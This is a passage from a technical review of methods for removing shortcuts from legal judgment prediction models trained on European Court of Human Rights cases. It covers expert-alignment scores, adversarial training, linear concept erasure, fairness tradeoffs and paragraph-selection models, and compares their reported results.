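The model's top three are paragraphs 1, 4 and 9. The expert marked two of them, so precision@Oracle is 2/3, or 67%. A random ranking would average 30%, the share of paragraphs that the expert marked, and would find at least two of the three marked paragraphs 18% of the time. A single case is therefore weak evidence, and any score should be compared with chance.

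### Alignment scores against chance

On the article-violation task, a random ranking scored 36.65% and the original baseline 40.10%. Deleting the paragraph numbers raised the score to 41.93%, and adding all three discriminators raised it to 45.95%. The fully deconfounded model also had the highest score on every other task. The p-values below come from a paired t-test, which compares this model with the cleaned baseline case by case.

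| Task | Random | Baseline | Cleaned baseline | Fully deconfounded model | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-violation, development set | 38.67 | 39.04 | 41.81 | 44.42 | 0.164 |
| Any-violation, test set | 28.22 | 29.73 | 31.53 | 34.48 | 0.013 |
| Allegation | 36.65 | 39.07 | 41.47 | 44.84 | 0.031 |
| Article-violation | 36.65 | 40.10 | 41.93 | 45.95 | 0.008 |
| Violation-given-allegation | 36.65 | 41.36 | 41.86 | 44.91 | 0.071 |

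On the any-violation task, the original baseline predicted outcomes with a macro-F1 of 81, but its agreement with the passages an expert marked was only 0.4 points above chance on the development set and 1.5 on the test set. This fits the evidence that it relied on paragraph numbers.

Santosh and colleagues attribute the ten-point gap between the two any-violation sets to the small samples and the split by date. The random scores suggest a simpler explanation. The expert marked about 39% of the paragraphs in the development cases and 28% in the test cases, so the test set is harder for any ranking. The fully deconfounded model beat random ranking by about the same margin on both sets, 5.8 and 6.3 points.

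Three of the five p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but making five comparisons increases the probability of getting at least one low p-value by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons. Only the result for the article-violation task is significant at the corrected threshold of 0.01. The slightly less strict Holm correction gives the same outcome, because it requires the second-lowest p-value to be at most 0.0125 and the actual value is 0.013.

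The consistency of the results provides some further support. Each model with a single discriminator also beat the cleaned baseline in all five comparisons. The vocabulary discriminator gave the largest gain everywhere except on the allegation task, where the length discriminator did slightly better. On the article-violation task, the separate gains were 1.6 points for country, 1.2 for length and 2.6 for vocabulary, and the combined gain was 4.0. However, these comparisons are not independent, because all the models for a task share one cleaned baseline and three of the tasks share the same 50 cases. If a cleaned baseline did badly by chance, every model compared with it would look better.

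The gain on the article-violation task is also small in practice. In cases with three relevant paragraphs, like Ms K.'s, four percentage points would mean one more correct paragraph in about every eight cases. If the t-test was two-sided, its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the gain of roughly 1 to 7 points. The best score is only about 15% of the way from a random ranking to full agreement with the expert.

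Santosh and colleagues conclude that deconfounding works in principle, but they call the improvement small and point out that every score is below 50%. Full agreement is not a realistic target, because lawyers also disagree about which passages matter. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) studies this disagreement.

### Did prediction get worse?

A model that stops using shortcuts might be expected to predict less accurately, since the test cases contain the same shortcuts as the training cases. The results were mixed:

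| Task and measure | Baseline | Cleaned baseline | Fully deconfounded model | Change from cleaned baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-violation, macro-F1 | 81.23 | 82.67 | 81.53 | −1.14 |
| Allegation, macro-F1 | 68.42 | 66.90 | 66.75 | −0.15 |
| Article-violation, macro-F1 | 58.80 | 58.35 | 58.06 | −0.29 |
| Article-violation, hard-macro-F1 | 55.30 | 55.62 | 53.74 | −1.88 |
| Violation-given-allegation, macro-F1 | 68.23 | 67.32 | 69.26 | +1.94 |
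| Violation-given-allegation, hard-macro-F1 | 58.95 | 58.80 | 60.58 | +1.78 |

Hard-macro-F1 counts only unsuccessful allegations as negatives. Suppose a model finds six of ten violations of Article 3 and raises two false alarms, one of them in a house-seizure case where nobody alleged a violation of Article 3. Its ordinary F1 is 12/(12 + 2 + 4) = 0.67. The hard version leaves out that false alarm, which raises F1 to 12/(12 + 1 + 4) = 0.71.

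By this definition, the hard score can never be lower than the ordinary one for the same predictions, because it only removes possible false alarms. But the published hard scores are all lower, by 2 to 4 points on the article-violation task and about 9 on the violation-given-allegation task. Santosh and colleagues must have calculated them differently, perhaps by averaging the F1 for violations with the F1 for non-violations. The scores can still rank the six models if the same formula applies to all of them, but their absolute values are hard to interpret.

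Alignment and predictive performance did not improve together. The article-violation task had the largest gain in alignment but also the largest drop in hard-macro-F1. On the violation-given-allegation task, prediction improved, but the gain in alignment could be due to chance.

The country discriminator lowered every prediction score on all four tasks. On the article-violation task, macro-F1 fell from 58.35 to 56.40. Scores would be expected to fall if the cleaned baseline had used the respondent state as a shortcut, but also if hiding the state removed legally relevant facts.

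The length discriminator did best on the violation-given-allegation task, with a macro-F1 of 69.79. Santosh and colleagues suggest that deconfounding can keep training from settling on a solution that relies on distractors. They also report that the length model predicted better than the original baseline on all three LexGLUE tasks, but in their own figures its macro-F1 on the allegation task is slightly lower than the baseline's (67.19 against 68.42).

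Changes of one or two points may also come from randomness in training. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained LEGAL-BERT five times on the article-violation task, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices in training. Macro-F1 averaged 67.0 with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. With that much variation, two runs of the same model would typically differ by one to two points. Santosh and colleagues report one score per model and no repeated runs.

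### What the expert saw in the heat maps

The researchers also asked their expert to judge the word scores directly. They sampled 40 cases from the violation-given-allegation task. For each article, they took one case with a violation and one without from each of the development and test sets. They then gave her heat maps from the cleaned baseline and the fully deconfounded model, in randomised form. The heat maps colour the words of a text according to their scores. She rated them from −2 to 2 for "sufficiency", meaning whether the model focused on enough words to arrive at the prediction, and for "irrelevance", meaning how many irrelevant words it focused on, with a higher rating for fewer.

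| Rating | Cleaned baseline | Fully deconfounded model |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.150 | 0.550 |
| Irrelevance | 0.475 | 0.625 |

Over 40 cases, the sufficiency ratings total 6 points for the cleaned baseline and 22 for the fully deconfounded model. The irrelevance ratings total 19 and 25, a difference that could come from rating six cases one step higher. The paper reports no significance test for either difference. All four averages are closer to the middle of the scale than to the top.

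The cleaned baseline gave high scores to scattered single words, while the fully deconfounded model gave them to longer, unbroken stretches of text. For example, in a sentence about who has to prove guilt in proceedings to commit a person to prison, the fully deconfounded model gave high scores to the whole sentence, but the cleaned baseline missed the second half. The expert noticed that the fully deconfounded model sometimes highlighted widely separated words that together indicated the outcome. But when one sentence contained two words pointing to opposite outcomes, the model tended to highlight only one of them.

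Highlighting more words makes a good sufficiency rating easier to get, because the highlights are more likely to include the important words. The irrelevance rating should get worse if the highlighting is indiscriminate, and it did not, so the extra words were probably not mere padding. But the sufficiency rating, which favours longer highlights, improved more. The expert may also have been able to guess which model produced a heat map from how densely it was coloured.

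### Whose marks, and for which question?

The same expert chose the distractors, marked the any-violation cases and rated the heat maps. If she regards an applicant's background as irrelevant, she will reject words such as "national" and "lawyer", the discriminators will steer the model away from them, and she will leave the paragraphs containing them unmarked. A higher score therefore shows that her word lists brought the model closer to her own reading of whole cases, but another lawyer might not see an improvement.

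She also knew many of the decisions already, so her marks may reflect what the Court went on to emphasise as well as what the facts alone suggest.

The choice of cases also limits the any-violation results. Each set of 25 contains 20 violation cases and 5 inadmissible ones, but no case in which the Court examined the complaint and found no violation. The alignment scores therefore don't cover the cases that would best show whether a model can follow a legal argument in the state's favour.

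The article-violation result depends less on a single expert's judgment, because the person who marked the paragraphs had no part in choosing the distractors. It is also the one that survives the correction for multiple comparisons. But that expert marked paragraphs that indicate an allegation, and Santosh and colleagues only assumed that these would also matter for deciding whether there was a violation.

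This assumption is often reasonable. The paragraph about Ms K.'s beating shows both what she can complain about and why she might win. But suppose the prosecutor had questioned every officer and obtained a second medical opinion. A paragraph about this investigation would weigh against a violation of Article 3, but an expert looking for allegations could leave it unmarked. A model that relied on it would then lose points for using a legally important fact. The scoring makes this more likely because, after squaring, words that lower the probability of a violation count the same as words that raise it. The researchers set negative word scores to zero only for the allegation task.

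Higher alignment on the article-violation task may therefore mean that the model got better at finding the subject of a complaint but not at judging it. The drop in hard-macro-F1 on that task is consistent with this reading, but a change of 1.9 points in one run is weak evidence.

### Do the word scores show what the model used?

Precision@Oracle depends on integrated gradients as well as on the model. If the method scores words inaccurately, a model may rely on the right paragraphs and still have a low Precision@Oracle. Namazov and colleagues tested the method on their own European Court classifier. They kept only the highest-scoring passages and measured how well these preserved the model's confidence (higher is better). The result was 0.26 for integrated gradients and 0.25 for randomly chosen passages. When they instead removed the passages and measured how far confidence fell, the result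 was 0.43 for integrated gradients and 0.45 for random passages.

Integrated gradients did better in a third test, in which the researchers deleted high-scoring words and retrained the model. The model's accuracy dropped sharply at first, as it should if those words were important. The evidence against the method is therefore mixed, but strong enough to make small differences in alignment uncertain. Random errors in the word scores would pull precision@Oracle towards chance, so deconfounding could raise it by making the scores less noisy, even if the model relied on much the same facts as before.

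Another study found near-chance agreement like that of Santosh and colleagues' baseline. Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024), in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, used a different standard of relevance, the paragraphs of the facts that the Court cites in its reasoning. They trained LEGAL-BERT to predict whether the Court had found an article violated, had rejected the allegation, or had received no allegation under it. The rank correlation between the model's paragraph scores and the Court's citations ranged from −0.04 to 0.02 across these three outcomes, where 0 means no relationship. They repeated the experiment with a transformer for longer texts to check whether LEGAL-BERT's short input explained the result.

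### Would other changes to training have done the same?

The 2022 study had no placebo test to check whether adding any discriminator would have had the same effect. El Kacemi and colleagues ran a placebo test for a different change to training, a penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. The penalty pushes apart the model's representations of opposite words for warmth and competence, two qualities that people commonly attribute to social groups. In the placebo version, they paired the same words at random.

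El Kacemi and colleagues then kept only the 5% of words that SHAP, a different explanation method, scored highest, and measured how far the prediction moved. A larger movement means a less accurate explanation. The movement increased from 0.128 to 0.170 with the real pairs and from 0.123 to 0.162 with the random pairs, so the meaning of the pairs made almost no difference to the explanations. Neither version made predictions noticeably fairer. The study did not measure agreement with legal experts, and its penalty is not a discriminator, so the result does not refute the gains in agreement with experts. But it shows that adding a training term can change word scores for reasons unrelated to the term's intended target.

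A single run can also be misleading. In their first run, the penalty seemed to improve macro-F1 by 1.4 points, but over all five seeds it lowered macro-F1 by 1.4 points on average. The paired t-test of Santosh and colleagues cannot detect this problem, because it keeps the two trained models fixed and estimates how much the result depends on which cases the expert marked.

Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023) did average their results over several runs in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*. They selected 4,500 European Court cases, each with a single violated article, and tried to make a transformer perform equally well on cases against Eastern European states and cases against all other states. Their alignment measure also sets its cut-off by the length of the reference rationale. On this measure, the baseline scored 48.8, and four methods of reducing bias scored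 between 49.2 and 50.5. Methods that train a model to select its own paragraphs scored higher, up to 57.1.

The four gains, of 0.4 to 1.7 points, are about as large as the gains of 0.5 to 1.8 points from the country discriminator alone. Two of Brandl and colleagues' methods used information about the respondent state. One showed the model more cases from the smaller group and gained 1.7 points. The other also gave more weight to the group on which the model did worse, and gained 1.0. A method that only discouraged overconfident predictions, without any information about the state, gained 1.1.

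## Does adversarial training remove the unwanted information?

Better agreement with an expert is only indirect evidence that a model has stopped encoding a distractor. A more direct check is to freeze the trained encoder and train a new classifier to predict the distractor from its document vectors. Santosh and colleagues do not report such a check or the final accuracy of their own discriminators. The word scores give some reason for doubt, because the fully deconfounded model still gave high scores to the beginnings of sentences, though less strongly than the cleaned baseline did. Santosh and colleagues had interpreted this pattern as sentence counting.

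### Reading an attribute back from the representation

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) ran this check on tweets. They trained a recurrent network either to tell positive from negative tweets or to recognise tweets that mentioned another user. They also trained a discriminator, behind a gradient reversal layer, to predict the author's race, gender or age. Their proxy for race was whether the tweet was in African-American or Standard American English. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right 50% of the time.

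After training, they froze the encoder and trained an attacker on its output. The attacker had the same architecture as the discriminator and used the same tweets. The discriminator's accuracy had stayed close to 50%, as if the attribute had disappeared, but the attacker did better in every setting:

| Main task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
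|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed between 16% and 59% of the attacker's advantage over guessing. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker's accuracy for race in the sentiment task was higher, at 59.7%.

A likely reason for the gap is that the discriminator is trained against an encoder that changes at every step, while the attacker can be trained on a fixed one for as long as necessary. Elazar and Goldberg ruled out a simpler explanation, that the encoder had removed the attributes from its training tweets but not from new ones, because attackers also recovered them from held-out parts of the training data, with accuracies of 58% to 64%. The tweets that attackers repeatedly classified correctly contained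 rarer words than the others, and the researchers suggest that such words appeared too rarely in training for the encoder to learn to neutralise them. Judgments contain many rare words that reveal the respondent state, such as the names of towns and prisons.

Stronger discriminators helped only a little. On the sentiment task, five parallel discriminators reduced the attacker's accuracy for race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but two raised it to 57.4%. With ten discriminators, or with a weight λ of 5, the network could not learn the main task at all. Elazar and Goldberg also made race correlate with sentiment, which is closer to the situation in court data. Adversarial training then lowered the attacker's accuracy from 73.5% to 60.6%, but only to between 64% and 69% when the discriminators were larger.

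These experiments used short texts and an older type of network, so their percentages do not apply to LEGAL-BERT. They show that the information was available, but not that the main classifier used it. Still, Santosh and colleagues used the same kind of objective and the same reversal layer, so low discriminator accuracy alone would not have shown that their models had removed the distractor information. The missing check would take little compute, since the attacker needs only the 400 numbers that the encoder produces for each case.

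### What linear erasure guarantees

Later methods edit the representation after training, which avoids the contest between encoder and discriminator. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the unwanted attribute from the vectors.
2. Remove from every vector the component along the direction that this classifier uses, so that the classifier becomes useless.
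3. Train a new linear classifier on what is left, and repeat until none does better than always choosing the most common answer.

One then builds a classifier for another task by retraining only its final linear layer on the edited vectors. That layer cannot use the attribute, because no linear classifier can detect it. This guarantee does not extend to nonlinear classifiers. Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on word vectors strongly associated with men or women. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

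Two papers criticize the repeated projections. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single well-chosen projection hides the attribute from linear classifiers about as well and changes the similarities between other words less. *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out that each projection shrinks the vectors, so repeating it would eventually reduce them to zero. Its alternative uses the gradients of a neural network instead of a linear classifier, so it can also remove nonlinear traces of the attribute, though presumably only those the network has found.

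*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated training with a formula. It proves that a linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if the average vector differs between groups. The formula makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance. The guarantee is exact for the data used to calculate the edit, but new cases may have slightly different averages.

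Equal averages can still leave a lot of information. Suppose one number in the document vector is always 0 for texts that contain "represented", −1 for half of the other texts and +1 for the rest. Both groups average 0, so a linear model trained in the usual way learns to ignore the number. But the rule "zero or not zero" separates the groups perfectly, and a neural network with a hidden layer, such as the outcome classifier of Santosh and colleagues, could learn such a rule. Linear erasure would protect their model only if they also replaced that classifier with a linear one.

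### The cost of hiding a cue that predicts the outcome

Even a perfect removal method would limit accuracy when the distractor correlates with the label. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a model's predictions are independent of a two-valued attribute, its error rates in the two groups defined by that attribute add up to at least the difference between the groups' base rates, which here are the shares of cases with a violation.

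Let p₁ be the base rate among cases that contain the word "represented" and p₀ the base rate among the others. Since the predictions are independent of the word, the model predicts a violation for the same share q of each group.

1. In the group with the word, a share p₁ of the cases are violations and the model predicts a share q. Correct predictions add equally to both shares, so only errors can make them differ. The error rate e₁ is therefore at least |p₁ − q|.
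2. By the same reasoning, the error rate e₀ in the other group is at least |p₀ − q|.
3. Adding the two gives e₁ + e₀ ≥ |p₁ − q| + |p₀ − q| ≥ |p₁ − p₀|, because the distance from p₁ to p₀ cannot be longer than a route that goes through q.

In the training set for the any-violation task, about 3,017 cases contain the word "represented", and 604 of them (20%) are violations. Of the 4,083 cases without the word, 2,947 (72%) are violations. If a model predicts violations at the same rate in both groups, its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least 0.52. For example, if it predicts a violation in half of each group, it gets at least 30% of the cases with the word wrong and at least 22% of the others. Overall accuracy can be highest when the model predicts a violation in 72% of each group. It could then be right about every case without the word, but would be wrong about at least 52%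 of the cases with it, for an overall accuracy of at most 78%.

These figures are only illustrative, because Santosh and colleagues do not report how often the word appears in the test cases. The test set has proportionally fewer inadmissible cases, so the gap there is probably smaller. Their vocabulary model lost less than one point of macro-F1 on this task. This may be because hiding the words hardly reduces performance, or because the model did not hide them. Comparing the share of predicted violations among test cases with and without each word would help to show which explanation is right.

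The minimum error is lower when the information is only partly hidden. Zhao and Gordon show that the bound falls by the difference between the rates at which the model predicts violations in the two groups. With predicted rates of 40% and 60%, the minimum in the example would be 0.32 instead of 0.52.

The bound also costs nothing if the model already makes that many errors. Zhao and Gordon trained a network to predict from census data whether people earned at least $50,000 a year. This was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women, so the bound was 0.197. The results for three weights on the discriminator's loss were:

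| Weight on the discriminator's loss | Sum of the two error rates | Difference in predicted rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no discriminator) | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 5 | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.360 | 0.028 |

A weight of 5 removed most of the dependence on gender and added only 0.02 to the errors. Raising the weight to 50 added another 0.065 to the errors and removed almost none of the remaining dependence. If the same happens with court data, a large drop in accuracy may mean that the weight is too high rather than that the distractor has been successfully hidden.

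One response to the bound is to require something weaker than independence. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) considers equal error rates, which a perfect classifier can achieve whatever the base rates. This condition is too weak to rule out shortcuts. The rule that tests only for the word "represented" is wrong in 20% of the training cases that contain the word and 28% of those that don't, so it comes fairly close to equal error rates even though it uses only the shortcut.

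Another reply is to require independence only among cases with the same outcome, as Veitch and colleagues recommend when the label influences the text. Ravfogel and colleagues used a version of this condition because they noticed that a classifier could fail to predict gender across a whole set of biographies but still predict it among the nurses. In each round, they trained the linear classifier on examples from one randomly chosen occupation.

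If violation rates differ between cases with and without a word, document vectors cannot be independent of that word both overall and within each outcome and still predict the outcome. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for linear classifiers, and the figures for "represented" show why. Suppose erasure has made the average document vector independent of the word within each outcome, so that the average is v for violations and n for non-violations, with or without the word. Cases with the word then average 0.20v + 0.80n, and cases without it average 0.72v + 0.28n. The difference, 0.52(v − n), is zero only if v equals n, and then no linear classifier can predict the outcome. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the result beyond linear classifiers, showing that imposing both kinds of independence removes all predictive signal.

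He and colleagues also show how an ordinary attacker test can mislead. In their chest X-rays, a collapsed lung often appears together with a chest tube used to treat it. After they applied LEACE, an attacker trying to detect the tube did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone, which looks like successful removal. But the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. A version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each diagnosis recovered most of the accuracy lost with ordinary LEACE, and the tube remained about as detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

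He and colleagues tested only images, but the same problem exists in court data, where the outcome alone predicts the presence of "represented" about 75% of the time. An attacker that scores 75% may be detecting only the outcome, and one that scores less may still detect the word among the non-violation cases. It is therefore more useful to run the attacker separately on violation and non-violation cases.

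### Mitigation without a list of cues

A discriminator can only target distractors that someone has specified. Some newer methods are designed to find shortcut-prone examples automatically, on the assumption that shortcuts make examples easy for the model.

*BLIND* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) adds a "success detector", a small classifier that predicts from the main model's representation whether the main model will get the example right. The detector is not given the task. If it can still predict success or failure confidently, Orgad and Belinkov take this as a sign that the main model is relying on something simple. They then multiply the example's loss by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the probability the detector assigned to the main model's actual success or failure and γ sets the strength of the down-weighting. With γ = 2, an example with s = 0.9 keeps 1% of its weight and one with s = 0.5 keeps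 25%.

Orgad and Belinkov tested BLIND with BERT on classifying the sentiment of tweets, with race as the hidden attribute, and the occupations in short biographies, with gender as the hidden attribute. One measure of fairness was the difference between groups in the share of each class that the model classified correctly. On the tweets, BLIND reduced this difference from 0.267 to 0.240, and accuracy fell from 77.9% to 76.1%. A version that was given each author's race reduced the difference to 0.124. On the biographies, BLIND left the difference unchanged at about 0.14 and accuracy fell by almost 4 points, although other fairness measures improved. They also trained a control model whose detector learned random labels, and its results did not differ significantly from those of ordinary training.

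Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, change the representations instead of the weights. They first train a small model, which tends to pick up shortcuts. The examples it gets right form the majority and those it gets wrong form the minority. Whenever the main model then trains on a majority example, the program mixes in a random minority example with the same label:

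z = (1 − λ) × majority vector + λ × minority vector

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5, unrelated to the λ of adversarial training. On the any-violation task, the small model would probably classify most inadmissible cases correctly because of the opening formula, and misclassify many admissible cases without a violation. Mixing these two kinds of cases would dilute the formula, and the label "non-violation" would still be correct for both.

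On three datasets of sentence pairs, the method of Korakakis and colleagues raised average accuracy on test sets where the usual shortcuts fail from 50.7% to 67.1%. The best of nine earlier methods reached 63.2%. Accuracy on ordinary test cases barely changed (87.8% and 87.4%). They also measured how easily a probe could read known shortcuts from the representations. Several earlier methods made the shortcuts easier to read than ordinary training did, even though they improved accuracy on the difficult test sets. The new method made the shortcuts slightly harder to read, but the difference was within the variation between runs. Higher accuracy on the difficult test sets therefore does not prove that the shortcut information has been removed.

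Neither paper tests its method on court data. Orgad and Belinkov used only short texts and say that the effect on longer ones is unclear. The assumption that easy predictions rely on spurious features is also weaker in law. For example, if a civil case took fifteen years to reach a judgment, a violation of the right to a fair trial within a reasonable time is easy to predict for a sound legal reason. BLIND might reduce the weight of such cases along with those that contain the opening formula.

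Wrong labels are a particular risk for interpolation, because a mislabelled case looks like a minority example. In the audit by Namazov and colleagues, 285 of the training cases labelled "non-violation" were neither non-violations nor wholly inadmissible. Some of them were violations that the keywords had missed. A small model would tend to classify these as violations, and interpolation would then mix their vectors into the non-violation class. Korakakis and colleagues found their method more robust than five alternatives when they corrupted 5% of the labels at random, but the errors in the audit are not random.

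### Results on court data

In FairLex, the broadest test of adversarial removal on legal texts, Chalkidis and colleagues compared it with three other methods on cases from four courts. Group DRO gives more weight to groups whose loss is currently higher. V-REx penalises differences in loss between groups. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) aims to learn a representation on which the same classifier works best for every group. All four methods require a group label for each case and draw equal numbers of cases from each group during training, so the fair comparison is with ordinary training on batches balanced in the same way.

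The researchers predicted which articles were violated in European Court of Human Rights cases, and compared macro-F1 scores for cases against Central and Eastern European states with scores for cases against all other states. The scores for the higher-scoring group are calculated from the published averages.

| Training method | Lower-scoring group | Higher-scoring group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.9 | 61.5 |
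| Ordinary, balanced batches | 48.9 | 59.9 |
| Adversarial removal | 47.9 | 59.7 |
| Group DRO | 49.8 | 60.2 |
| IRM | 48.1 | 59.5 |
| V-REx | 48.3 | 60.9 |

All four methods improved performance on the weaker group compared with ordinary training, but balanced batches alone improved it more than any of the four except Group DRO, which was only 0.9 points ahead. The discriminator therefore brought no visible benefit. The size of the original gap is also uncertain, because the paper elsewhere reports different scores, 48.7 and 70.2, for ordinary training on the same two groups.

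The respondent state was also the attribute for which adversarial removal worked best, out of the ten that Chalkidis and colleagues tested across the four courts. For the other nine, which included the applicant's age and the region where a case began, adversarial removal lowered both the average score and the weakest group's score compared with ordinary training. The worst result came from US Supreme Court cases grouped by whether the decision was liberal or conservative. The average score there fell from 78.1 to 41.0, which suggests that training became unstable or that the discriminator removed much of what the classifier needed to recognise a case's topic.

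None of the other methods did well everywhere. Chalkidis and colleagues point out that such methods had succeeded mainly in controlled experiments, whereas in their data the groups and labels are unbalanced and their proportions change over time. However, they measured whether a model performs equally well for different groups, not whether it ignores the group. A model could use the respondent state in every case and still score equally well across groups, or ignore it and do worse on one group because that group's cases are harder.

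## Do other remedies work better?

Adversarial training teaches a model to ignore certain information. Another approach is to have the model select part of the text and base its prediction only on that part. If a classifier may use only three of the ten paragraphs in Ms K.'s case, a lawyer can check those three, and a shortcut elsewhere in the text should have no effect. Researchers call this rationale extraction "by construction", because the selection is part of the model. Integrated gradients, by contrast, estimates after the prediction which parts of the text the model used.

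### Making the model choose its paragraphs

Chalkidis and colleagues built such a model in 2021 for the allegation task. It processes a case in five steps.

1. A small version of LEGAL-BERT turns each paragraph into a vector, without access to the other paragraphs. The model accepts up to 50 paragraphs of 256 words each.
2. Two further transformer layers adjust each paragraph vector in light of the others.
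3. One branch of the network gives each paragraph a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.5, the mask value z is 1 and the model keeps the paragraph. Otherwise z is 0.
4. Another branch computes a second vector for each paragraph and multiplies it by z, so a rejected paragraph becomes a row of zeros.
5. The model takes the highest value in each position across all paragraphs, and a final layer turns the result into one probability for each of 40 articles.

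Because of the cut-off in step 3, a tiny change in a score usually leaves the mask unchanged, so the gradient is zero and the network cannot learn which paragraphs to choose. The researchers therefore apply the cut-off when the model makes a prediction but skip it when they calculate gradients.

Without further constraints, the model could simply keep everything. A sparsity loss discourages this:

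L_s = | T − (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_N) / N |

Here N is the number of paragraphs and T is the target share. Chalkidis and colleagues set T to 0.3 because the Court's own reasoning refers to about 30% of the paragraphs. If the model keeps five of Ms K.'s ten paragraphs, the loss is |0.3 − 0.5| = 0.2.

A short selection can still leave out important evidence. The comprehensiveness loss therefore compares the selected paragraphs with the rejected ones:

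L_g = max(L_p − L_p′ + h, 0)

L_p is the prediction loss when the model uses the selected paragraphs, L_p′ is the loss when it uses the rejected ones, and h is the margin by which L_p should be lower than L_p′. With losses of 0.3 and 0.5 and a margin of 0.4, L_g is 0.2, so training pushes the model to move useful paragraphs into the selection. A good margin is hard to find when some articles are much easier to predict than others, so the researchers also tried comparing the predicted probabilities or penalising similarity between the two document vectors.

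Beating the rejected paragraphs is a weak requirement. Suppose the model keeps the beating and the doctor's record but misses the prosecutor's decision to close the file. Its selection probably still predicts better than the rest of the text. Chalkidis and colleagues added a singularity loss, which compares the mask Z with a random mask Zʳ of the target size:

L_r = γ × L_g(Z, Zʳ), where γ = 1 − cos(Z, Zʳ)

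The factor γ lowers the penalty when the two masks overlap. If the model keeps paragraphs 4, 6 and 9 and the random mask keeps 1, 6 and 8, they share one paragraph out of three, so the cosine is 1/3 and γ is 2/3. The program draws a new random mask for each case in every pass through the training data, so the model's selection has to do better than many alternatives, but not every possible one.

### Did the selected paragraphs match the expert's?

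Chalkidis and colleagues compared the selections with the expert's marks on 50 test cases, which Santosh and colleagues later reused. The comparison used mean R-precision, which, like precision@Oracle, sets the cut-off at the number of paragraphs the expert marked. The scores are averages over five training runs.

| Training method | Agreement with the expert | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 35.1 | 1.7 |
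| Sparsity | 51.9 | 5.7 |
| Sparsity and comprehensiveness, original form | 48.9 | 6.5 |
| Sparsity and comprehensiveness, document vectors | 50.9 | 3.2 |
| Sparsity and singularity | 53.6 | 2.3 |
| Supervision with the Court's references | 51.4 | 6.7 |

Nearly all the improvement over chance comes from forcing the model to select a limited number of paragraphs. The singularity loss adds only 1.7 points, well within the variation between runs, but it makes the results more stable.

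The model in the last row was trained on examples of good paragraph selections. Nobody had marked thousands of training cases by hand, so the researchers used the paragraphs that the Court cites in its reasoning and penalised the model for differing from them. This supervision did no better than the singularity loss. The expert found the Court's references noisy, because they leave out some relevant facts and include others for technical reasons, such as a national court's rejection of the applicant's claim. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because the supervised model was no better at matching those references either (43.1, against 45.1 with the singularity loss).

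A selected paragraph can also serve as a shortcut. The models often selected references to health problems and medical examinations as support for an Article 3 complaint, even without concrete evidence of ill-treatment. They likewise used appeals to higher courts as a sign of Article 5.

The mask also doesn't fully exclude the rejected text, because step 2 mixes the paragraphs before the model applies the mask. The vector for paragraph 4 can therefore carry information from paragraph 1, as Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge. This probably matters little for accuracy, since the singularity model's micro-F1 fell only from 72.8 to 70.5 when it received the selected paragraphs alone. With only the rejected paragraphs, it still reached 55.9, compared with 30.8 for a random classifier, which means that much of the predictive information lies outside the selection.

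In the 2022 adversarial study, the fully deconfounded model scored 44.84 on the same task and marks, against 36.65 for a random ranking. Relative to chance, selection seems to do more than twice as well as deconfounding. However, Chalkidis and colleagues ranked only the paragraphs their model had selected, using its own selection scores, while Santosh and colleagues ranked all paragraphs by squared integrated gradients, which may misrepresent what a model used. The models also differed in size and in the number of articles they predicted (40 and 10, respectively), and the 2022 scores come from single runs. Any of these could explain part of the gap.

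The comparison by Brandl and colleagues is more informative because it comes from a single study. Selection also raised agreement with experts more than any method of reducing bias did in that study, so it looks like the more promising approach. But Chalkidis and colleagues tested only the allegation task, not whether their model would find the facts that decide whether a complaint succeeds.

### Restricting attention to "causal" words

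Other remedies use ideas about cause and effect. *FAIR* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2023) softens the training labels of Chinese labour cases according to estimated causal effects. Chen and colleagues try to control which words a model can combine.

In Chen and colleagues' causal model, irrelevant information (N) can mislead a classifier in two ways. The classifier may link N directly to the outcome, or it may pick up N because N occurs together with the decisive information (C), as function words do in every sentence. Chen and colleagues propose a sampling method, CIESAM, that filters N out of the training texts, and an attention method, CASAM, that limits how words from N and C interact inside the transformer. By their count, CASAM, if applied perfectly, would rule out all ten of the wrong patterns that can fit the training data, while CIESAM would rule out only some.

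Both methods need a program that can tell C from N. Chen and colleagues use open information extraction, a technique that turns sentences into short statements of the form subject, predicate, object:

1. One tool finds expressions that refer to the same person or thing, such as "the first applicant" and "she".
2. Another extracts the statements, for example "the first applicant / had received / supplement".
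3. The program merges matching subjects and objects and drops statements that largely repeat earlier ones.
4. It arranges the rest as a graph and derives a table A from it. The entry for a pair of words is 1 if the graph marks their combination as causal and 0 otherwise.

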